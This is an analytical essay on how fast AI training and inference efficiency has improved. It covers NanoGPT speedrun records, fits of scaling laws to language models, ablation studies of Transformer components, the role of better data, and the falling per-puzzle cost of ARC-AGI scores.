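Until the summer of 2026, the speedrun record fell in many small steps. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. The first 74 cut the time from 214 to 68 seconds, a factor of 3.2. Half of those records saved 1% or less, and only three saved more than 5%. The next two records together cut the time by a further factor of 10.

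The record of 39.9 seconds combined many changes, including a smaller network and less precise arithmetic. Brunborg's own record of 6.7 seconds came mainly from adding a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. Brunborg built the table using the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help because language models learn little from passages that appear only a few times in training, and web text is full of quotations, facts and stock phrases that recur only occasionally.

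With hints, the loss on passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and similar texts fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. Most of the benefit came from more mundane repeated text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

If Gundlach's calculation used 6.7 seconds as its end point and measured time instead of operations, the annual gain since 2019 would be about 2.4-fold rather than 1.6-fold. A single record can therefore change a seven-year average considerably. But the jump is small compared with those for the transatlantic cable or the first nuclear weapons. The record time fell 2.5-fold between January 2025 and March 2026, and at that rate the last jump would have taken a little over two years.

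The step is more impressive when measured in labour. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. The effort per improvement seemed roughly unchanged since January 2025, which surprised METR, because easy improvements should run out first. At that rate, going from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in 1% steps would have taken about 2,800 hours and cost over $400,000. METR's estimate is very rough, but a large improvement was clearly still available after more than 90 records in one of the most closely studied training problems.

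### How far the measurements generalise

A contest with one target rewards anything that helps reach it. One speedrun record came from ruling out impossible continuations while the model was being scored, which saved 0.4% of the time without teaching the model anything. Brunborg's table gives a much larger gain and is a more general idea, but it helps with text that has appeared before, such as a familiar quotation, and low loss on that text doesn't imply that the model reasons better.

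Gundlach found a sign of such over-tuning in the earlier records too. The speedrun's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, but the main innovations of those years gave only a 2.85-fold gain in experiments. Over-tuning need not explain the whole difference, because the experiments may have missed some innovations. The GPT-2 cost series has a similar weakness, because FineWeb-Edu may suit the tests Karpathy chose better than it suits language in general.

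Some tricks work only at one model size. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that the methods behind certain records probably won't carry over to larger models. Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, but some of them failed there, and settings tuned on a small model were often wrong for a larger one, so nanochat accepts only changes that work at every size it can train. In Gundlach's comparison, though, the speedrun's methods gave only slightly smaller gains for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. Frontier models are far larger than that, and METR expects quite different methods to matter for them.

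The starting point may also be poor because nobody had tried to make it efficient. OpenAI wanted to find out what GPT-2 could do and had little reason to minimise a bill of $43,000. Such inefficiency can be reduced quickly. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a newer contest to train a small model that makes predictions from tables of data, in which contestants cut the training time from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, an 81-fold speed-up. Gains of this kind are real, but they are weak evidence of how fast efficiency will improve once developers have tuned the system carefully.

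These figures exclude the cost of finding the better method. At $24 an hour for the machine, the first speedrun record cost $18 to reproduce and the latest about 4 cents, yet each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of labour. The AlexNet comparison likewise counts only the final training run. EfficientNet's designers found its layout by an automated search, and Hernandez and Brown point out that such searches can add a lot to the total cost.

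The most important omission is progress towards abilities that the old model lacked. An old score can serve as a target only after some system has reached it, so the method leaves out every improvement that first made the ability practical. Hernandez and Brown give the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. Enlarging DQN, an earlier system that learned to play Atari games, until it could play Go as well might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Similarly, their 44-fold figure could greatly understate how much image recognition improved between 2012 and 2019, because it excludes AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems.

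Many later advances in language models don't show up in a GPT-2 comparison either. Byrnes lists training on human feedback, reasoning in long chains, using software tools and handling images, none of which makes it cheaper to reach GPT-2's score. Karpathy compares talking to the $48 model to talking to a kindergartener. The 900-fold fall in cost is therefore good evidence of how inefficient GPT-2's training was, but not of how much cheaper today's best models could become.

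## Statistical and experimental estimates of progress in training efficiency

Estimates based on the compute needed to reach an old score depend on which score researchers choose. Better methods look unimportant if the score is easy enough for an early model to reach with some extra compute, but decisive if it is so hard that an early model might need an enormous amount of compute or might never reach it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that, for image recognition, this choice changes the estimated rate of progress by about a factor of ten.

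In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single formula to about a hundred vision models of different ages and sizes, so they did not have to choose a target level of performance. They estimated that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the estimate is compatible with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had found for matching AlexNet's performance. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of the models' improvement to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

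### One formula for 231 language models

Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then took the same approach to language in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's loss on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a *scaling law*, a formula for how loss falls as models grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data.

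Ho's team assumed that better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and data, and that each effect grows by its own fixed percentage every year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the two improvements multiply. If better methods doubled the value of each parameter every 24 months and of each token every 12 months, they would halve the compute needed for the same performance every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

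The fitted formula gave an estimated halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted the performance of held-out models gave a combined estimate of 7.8 months.

The study's best-known estimate comes from extending the trend over 2014 to 2023, which implies that better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Over nine years, small differences in the halving time change this estimate greatly. A halving time of 7.5 months gives 22,000, while 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The ends of the confidence interval give about 190 and 17 million.

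Ho's team called the extrapolation naive and pointed out that their data did not directly show a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, and the team attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets rather than to better methods.

### Differences between developers

The formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains how this can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a developer with unusually good methods can beat its competitors with a modest amount of data, so it doesn't collect more. Models trained on little data then look surprisingly good, so the formula underestimates how much data helps and attributes too much of the overall improvement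 to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the bias is in the opposite direction.

In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of improvement in methods was 45% a year. The formula gave an estimate of 93% when better methods tended to be used with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to be used with more (+0.5).

Whitfill suspects that the published rate is too high. In experiments that hold the method fixed and vary the data, β is about 0.37, but Ho's team estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so using the experimental value makes the estimated rate about nine times lower. Over nine years, that would reduce the gain from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of about 3.

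Whitfill describes the factor of nine as a first pass, and it is probably much too large. A threefold total gain is hard to reconcile with direct measurements, such as the Transformer's 61-fold saving over a translation system only three years older. Ho's team also left E out of their preferred formula, which weakens the measured effects of data and time in the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes.

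### Newer and faster estimates

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Their main method implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, and two alternative methods give 10-fold and 20-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with an ability that already exists.

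In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. This covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If both figures are right, better software now contributes more than additional compute does, the reverse of what Ho's team found for 2014 to 2023.

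Ho finds a rate of 10-fold a year suspicious, though. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But the two networks have broadly similar designs. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, or from a few changes that help more as models get larger.

### Reversing one change at a time

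*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this with experiments. It replaced the single number usually given for a compute-equivalent gain with a function, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the performance that the old method reaches with C operations. If f(C) is constant, one small experiment is enough to measure it. If it changes with C, the improvement is a *scale-dependent gain*, and a small experiment can badly misjudge its value for a large model.

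They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or reverse one component to see how much it contributes. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer optimizer, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
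| A newer way of representing word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

These gains didn't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with an older activation function, rescaling method, word-order encoding and schedule. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes gives an expected 3.55-fold improvement in efficiency from the retro version to the modern one, but the measured improvement was 1.33-fold. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the expected improvement was 21.7-fold and the measured one was 7.9-fold.

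Their explanation is that the parts of each design suit one another. A Ford Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Estimates that multiply separately measured gains, which are common in this field, are therefore likely to be too high.

### Gains that grow with scale

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. They estimated the unavoidable loss on their web text at 1.9. The rest of the loss shrank in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. Setting the two equal, with constants a and b, gives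 the gain:

a × C^(−0.067) = b × (C/f)^(−0.093), so f grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28.

The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

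The retro Transformer's loss fell almost as fast with compute as the modern one's, with an exponent of −0.089. Taken literally, the small difference in exponents would make the modern version's advantage grow by a factor of 1.8 over six orders of magnitude of compute, but the team treats the advantage as constant.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistaken rule for how to divide extra compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models about 5.4 times larger and train them on about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. The two rules give similar results over the range that Kaplan's group tested, but beyond it the older rule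 wastes more and more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed progress up to 2023 by extending their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models that year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule gives a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6. The last factor includes a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The unrounded factors multiply to 3,360. On a log scale, where multiplied factors add up, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

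This total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000, but its uncertainty is larger than that gap. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Even if the curves still have to match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by a quarter moves the total to 485 or 35,860. An earlier version of the calculation gave 6,930.

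Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team got a better LSTM by turning off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. The claim that the gain grows with scale is better supported than any particular estimate of the total gain, because the experiments themselves show a difference in slope. Another group had found the same pattern in speech models, although several studies of other design changes found little effect on the slope.

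### One change that looks like steady progress

When an innovation's efficiency gain grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise in years when nobody improves anything. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the Transformer is 20 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 models, and 200 times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only make them bigger. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency still rises tenfold in seven years, or 39% a year.

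Gundlach and colleagues' curves also show that the measured growth rate depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer the gain stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero.

It's less clear how far this explains the 8-month halving time. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the data contain many Transformers of different sizes from different years, so the formula should have shown no progress among them if later ones were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. This objection would be strong if the data were better, but compute and publication date rose together so closely that the formula has trouble separating their effects. When Ho's team fitted Transformers and older designs separately, they assumed that the Transformer's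 advantage was nearly the same at every scale, and estimated it at 7.2-fold. Any growth in the advantage beyond that had to appear elsewhere in the fit, most likely as general progress over time.

### How good the first Transformer was

If most of the measured progress came from adopting the Transformer and then enlarging it, the original design must already have been fairly good. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning method since 2018 have cut training compute by less than a factor of ten. This allows for a factor of up to 3 from mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5 from the smaller changes in the ablations and 2 from tricks those experiments did not cover, which multiply to 9.

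This leaves out the Chinchilla correction, which Byrnes treats as part of choosing the right settings for a Transformer. But developers didn't know those settings for the first few years, so an estimate of how inefficient the early models actually were should include it. At 2023 scale, including it raises the factor from 9 to about 33.

The allowance for mixture-of-experts designs may also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of these designs grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but both suggest that a constant factor of 2 or 3 understates the gain for large models.

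Another commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the ablations didn't cover, including the optimizer Muon, which the commenter says gives a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that the study deliberately stopped in 2023. The NanoGPT speedrun's roughly 30-fold reduction in operations also suggests a factor larger than ten, at least for contestants who tune everything to one small target.

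### Data, long context and unpublished methods

The case for a much larger gap rests mainly on factors that these experiments held fixed, above all the training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have replaced much of the raw web text with material aimed at the skills they want, so newer models improve on those skills but not on everything. For example, Millidge expects that Llama 2, from 2023, still beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. The data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Millidge believes came mostly from large AI developers.

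*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and Han for the Dwarkesh Podcast, measured the effects of better public datasets and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked a published recipe and a public text dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two. They scored each model on ten fairly easy question sets. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

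Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both improved training efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while the product would be 44-fold. The estimate of 3.7-fold for recipes fits Byrnes's view that the learning method has improved by less than a factor of ten since 2018, although the models were again small.

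Better data probably can't explain all of the gap between 3,360 and 22,000. Ho's team measured loss on fixed collections such as Wikipedia articles, and better-chosen training text should help less with that than with questions about knowledge and reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

The benefit of filtering may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs more selective data because its capacity is limited, whereas a large one has room for mediocre text and benefits from the extra quantity. Forethought cites a study that found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. However, Patel and Han tested only public text, not material written by paid experts or generated by other models.

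Training a model on another model's output can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so it doesn't show how little compute the first developer could have used to produce the same ability.

Improvements in handling long documents are even harder to quantify. The original Transformer needed so much memory for long texts that the chips spent most of their time waiting. Since 2019 researchers have found several ways to reduce this problem. Byrnes considers them very important but has found no estimate of their value in compute. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, so they couldn't have detected much of this benefit.

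Large developers may also have methods that they don't publish. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched the HellaSwag scores of two openly documented model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the difference, and Gopher even used the inefficient Kaplan rule. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Either unpublished methods or the additional books could explain the result, and outsiders can't tell which without access to the data.

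Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has inside knowledge of such methods. In 2025 he guessed that improvements in methods and efficiency were producing a gain of about 4-fold a year, made up of many gains of around 1.2-fold, some of 2-fold and an occasional one of 10-fold. Over seven years, that rate would give a factor of 16,000. But Amodei offered 4-fold as the current rate, and he cited a 2020 estimate of only 1.68-fold a year, which would give a factor of 38 over the same period.

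Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. Inside the company this is a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be wrong to add it. However, Byrnes admits having no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal. The published evidence supports a combined efficiency gain from data and methods in the tens since 2019, but it can't rule out the gain in the thousands that Amodei's rate would imply.

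### Which design counts as the first

In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency gap to the best method of 2023 varies widely with the starting point.

| First design | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10^16 | about 20 |
| LSTM | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,360 |
| Early Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 1.3 × 10^22 | about 10 |
| Early Transformer, sized correctly | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 |

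If mixture-of-experts designs give a 7-fold gain at this scale instead of 2-fold, the last three gaps become roughly 12,000, 34 and 9. The LSTM's gap to the 2023 method would still be hundreds of times larger than the Transformer's.

Estimated rates of progress depend just as much on scale. Using the earlier version of the reconstruction, Forethought calculates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold for models held at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to 13, and the switch to Transformers still provides nearly all of the gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an even slower rate among the estimates it combines. That estimate, also from the earlier version, counts only improvements that are equally useful at every scale and gives a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023,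 or about 9% a year.

In 2016 nobody could have measured how far the LSTM was from optimal, because most of its disadvantage appears only at scales that no one had reached. The first AGI could be in the same position if it uses an old design at a scale where one not yet invented would be far more efficient. If a new design makes AGI possible, the first AGI may instead resemble the first Transformer, whose learning method left much less room for improvement.

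## How quickly a new AI ability becomes cheap

Released models benefit from things developers keep to themselves, such as unpublished methods and purchased data, which controlled experiments leave out. Once one model reaches a new ability, outsiders can see how long other developers take to match it with less training compute or at a lower price.

### The price of a given score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of running AI models, using archived prices from the comparison site Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies the lowest price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a test, according to Epoch AI's records. Counting tokens matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so an answer can cost more even when each token costs less. An earlier study found that prices per token fell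 10- to 1,000-fold a year.

The three tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). For each test, they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. β₂ gives the yearly change in the price of a fixed score. If it is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main analysis dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

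The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the faster price drop among all models to shrinking profit margins. To adjust for cheaper hardware, they divided by 1.43, assuming that the same computation gets 30% cheaper each year. But the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, and dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5 rather than 3.2.

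They credit the remaining factor of roughly three to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and copying from stronger models. That factor applies only to the models that offered the best value. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. Many developers presumably had goals other than a cheap score on that test.

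Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A newly reached ability therefore seems to get cheap quickly, while older abilities, which are already cheap, get cheaper slowly. The cost of running the record-holding model still rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took so much more computation. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but a 1% better score takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

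### Catching up with less training compute

MIRI used a simpler method to estimate that catch-up developers need 16 to 60 times less training compute each year. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, MIRI took the first model to reach each score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. It then drew a straight line through those models, with compute on a log scale, to find how fast the compute needed falls. At a score of 30, for example, five models set successive records between December 2024 and September 2025, and the compute needed fell at a rate of 16.6-fold a year.

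Across the lines for the scores that MIRI used in its average, the yearly fall ranged from 8.6-fold at a score of 20 to almost 30,000-fold at 45. The median over all the lines is 16-fold. The higher figure, 57-fold before rounding, is an average weighted by how informative MIRI judged each line to be. Without the line for a score of 45, and with the other weights unchanged, that average would be about 25-fold.

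One critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the result. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any normal model released later would look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 is the first model on the line for a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute about a week later, which is too soon for training methods to have improved that much.

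MIRI reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Several lines that contained neither model also gave 16- to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still considered the estimate too high, because later developers are more likely to have tuned their models to the tests and the questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also save training compute partly by using more computation each time they run.

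Two Alibaba models show how much this last point can matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of roughly 46-fold a year. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, and MIRI estimates that running them cost about $38, up from $3.40 for the older model. This may be part of why estimates based on training compute are so much higher than the roughly threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*.

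MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. The critic's forecast implied about 13-fold, and both thought 3-fold was too low. They were forecasting the compute needed to score 65 by September 2026, but the index has changed since then. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives that October 2026 model a score of 45, while a much older DeepSeek model scored 65.9 on the previous scale.

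### The falling price of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a family of puzzle tests maintained by the nonprofit ARC Prize. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI systems scored below 20% until 2024.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI with a low-compute setting and 88% with a high one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI later released a different model as o3, which scored 53% at its medium setting, so the cost of the preview is only an estimate. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* puts it at $17 to $20 per puzzle for the low setting. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts it at about $200, based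 on the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model.

The high setting of o3 used about 172 times as much compute as the low one. ARC Prize first estimated that the high setting cost around $3,000 per puzzle, then revised this to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* uses a figure of $4,500.

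A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a 390-fold fall in cost from $4,500. If the preview really cost $30,000 per puzzle, the fall was about 2,600-fold. Prices kept dropping in 2026. ARC Prize lists 88.0% for 67 cents per puzzle in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and 89.0% for 2 cents in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

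| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 76% | $17–20, later about $200 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 88% | $3,000–4,500, later perhaps $30,000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
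| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The price of a score of about 88% therefore fell by a factor of between 150,000 and 1.5 million in 19 months. Hardware can account for less than a factor of two of this, at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume. The fall is much smaller if measured from the preview's low setting at $200: 10,000-fold, or about 300-fold a year, though the later model also scores higher than that setting. Even 300-fold a year is about ten times the fastest yearly rate in *The Price of Progress*.

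ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, has a shorter but similar history. In late 2025, the company Poetiq scored 54% for $30 per puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for 4 cents per puzzle, a 750-fold drop in price. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score in that year's ARC Prize contest, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware, was 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

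A cheap model that matches the leaders on one test may still be far behind them on a harder one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover, and players score higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 98.5% of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, but at 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 has 100%. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 needed a special test setup to reach 100%.

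Company benchmarks can hide such differences. In a VentureBeat article on the model's launch, Franzen (2026) writes that the original September version beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both about two months old, on some benchmarks at very low prices. Franzen adds that early outside evidence gave more support to the claim that the model was good value than to the claim that it was clearly more intelligent. The September version scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, while both older models had passed 90%.

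Specialised systems closed much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 within months. On ARC Prize's list, no model had passed 31% before September 2026. By early December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 75.56% from an open-weight model running on a single graphics card. The scores come from separate leaderboards and may not be strictly comparable. Frieder's system also had help that general models don't get by default. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions, wrote down the rules it had confirmed, and saved scripts to reuse.

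### Why followers pay less, and what would carry over to AGI

Part of the fall in price requires no new discovery. OpenAI used 172 times as much compute to raise o3-preview's score from 76% to 88%. A company that wants to be first past a milestone may accept using that much more compute for such a gain, just as the first transatlantic flyers gave up nearly everything else for range. Later users can settle for a slightly lower score or wait for a model that reaches the same score in fewer attempts. Vahdati and colleagues think the 390-fold fall largely reflects less parallel computation on each puzzle.

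The first AGI may well be wasteful in the same way, since the cost of running record-setting models has been rising so quickly. If so, its owner could soon cut the cost without a stronger model, though probably with some loss of ability. The owner can save no more than it overspent at first, and such a saving is weak evidence of how much better the underlying software could become.

*Distillation*, the method behind DistilBERT, does need a stronger model. The smaller model learns to imitate the stronger model's written answers or its probabilities for each possible next token. The probabilities are especially informative because they show which alternatives were plausible according to the stronger model, whereas ordinary text shows only the word the writer chose. Frieder used a form of distillation to compress a 176-billion-parameter model, training a version that stores much of the network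 in three-bit numbers.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the catch-up rate comes from distillation, because developers often don't disclose it. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they believed to be distilled from their main estimate of progress in training efficiency, and got similar results with those models included. This is some evidence that distillation isn't the main cause, but undisclosed distillation could have affected both estimates.

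The developer of the first AGI won't have another AGI to distil from, so a catch-up rate of 20-fold a year doesn't show that somebody could have built the first one with a twentieth of the compute. Once an AGI exists, its owner can start distilling it immediately. Competitors can do so only if they can get enough of its output, which the owner may refuse to provide. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off access to Claude for OpenAI's employees.

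Competitors would still learn that AGI is possible. A developer who has seen a rival succeed can spend less on approaches that may never work and more on the one that did. Any published details save further effort. The first AGI's owner would find it hard to withhold this advantage, because it doesn't require access to the model. The advantage comes too late to make the first AGI cheaper, and nobody has measured how large it is.

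Some later developers get cheap results without copying a stronger model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned from the puzzles themselves, including the test set's worked examples but not its answers. It scored 44% on the public puzzles, about the same as another small model with 7 million parameters.

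Such savings may come from giving up generality. Vakde's model solves only ARC puzzles, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* includes the objection that Poetiq's methods may not transfer to other tasks. A developer trying to match the first AGI couldn't save money this way, because a system that handled only a few kinds of problem would not be an AGI.

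## How much room is left: the human brain and estimated limits of AI software

A proved limit would show how much further AI software could improve, which falling prices don't. Carnot found such a limit for steam engines, but nobody has found an overall one for AI software. A proof would need an exact statement of the task, and "all the intellectual work that people can do" is too vague. Even an exact statement might not be enough, because the 3SUM problem has one and its limit is still unknown.

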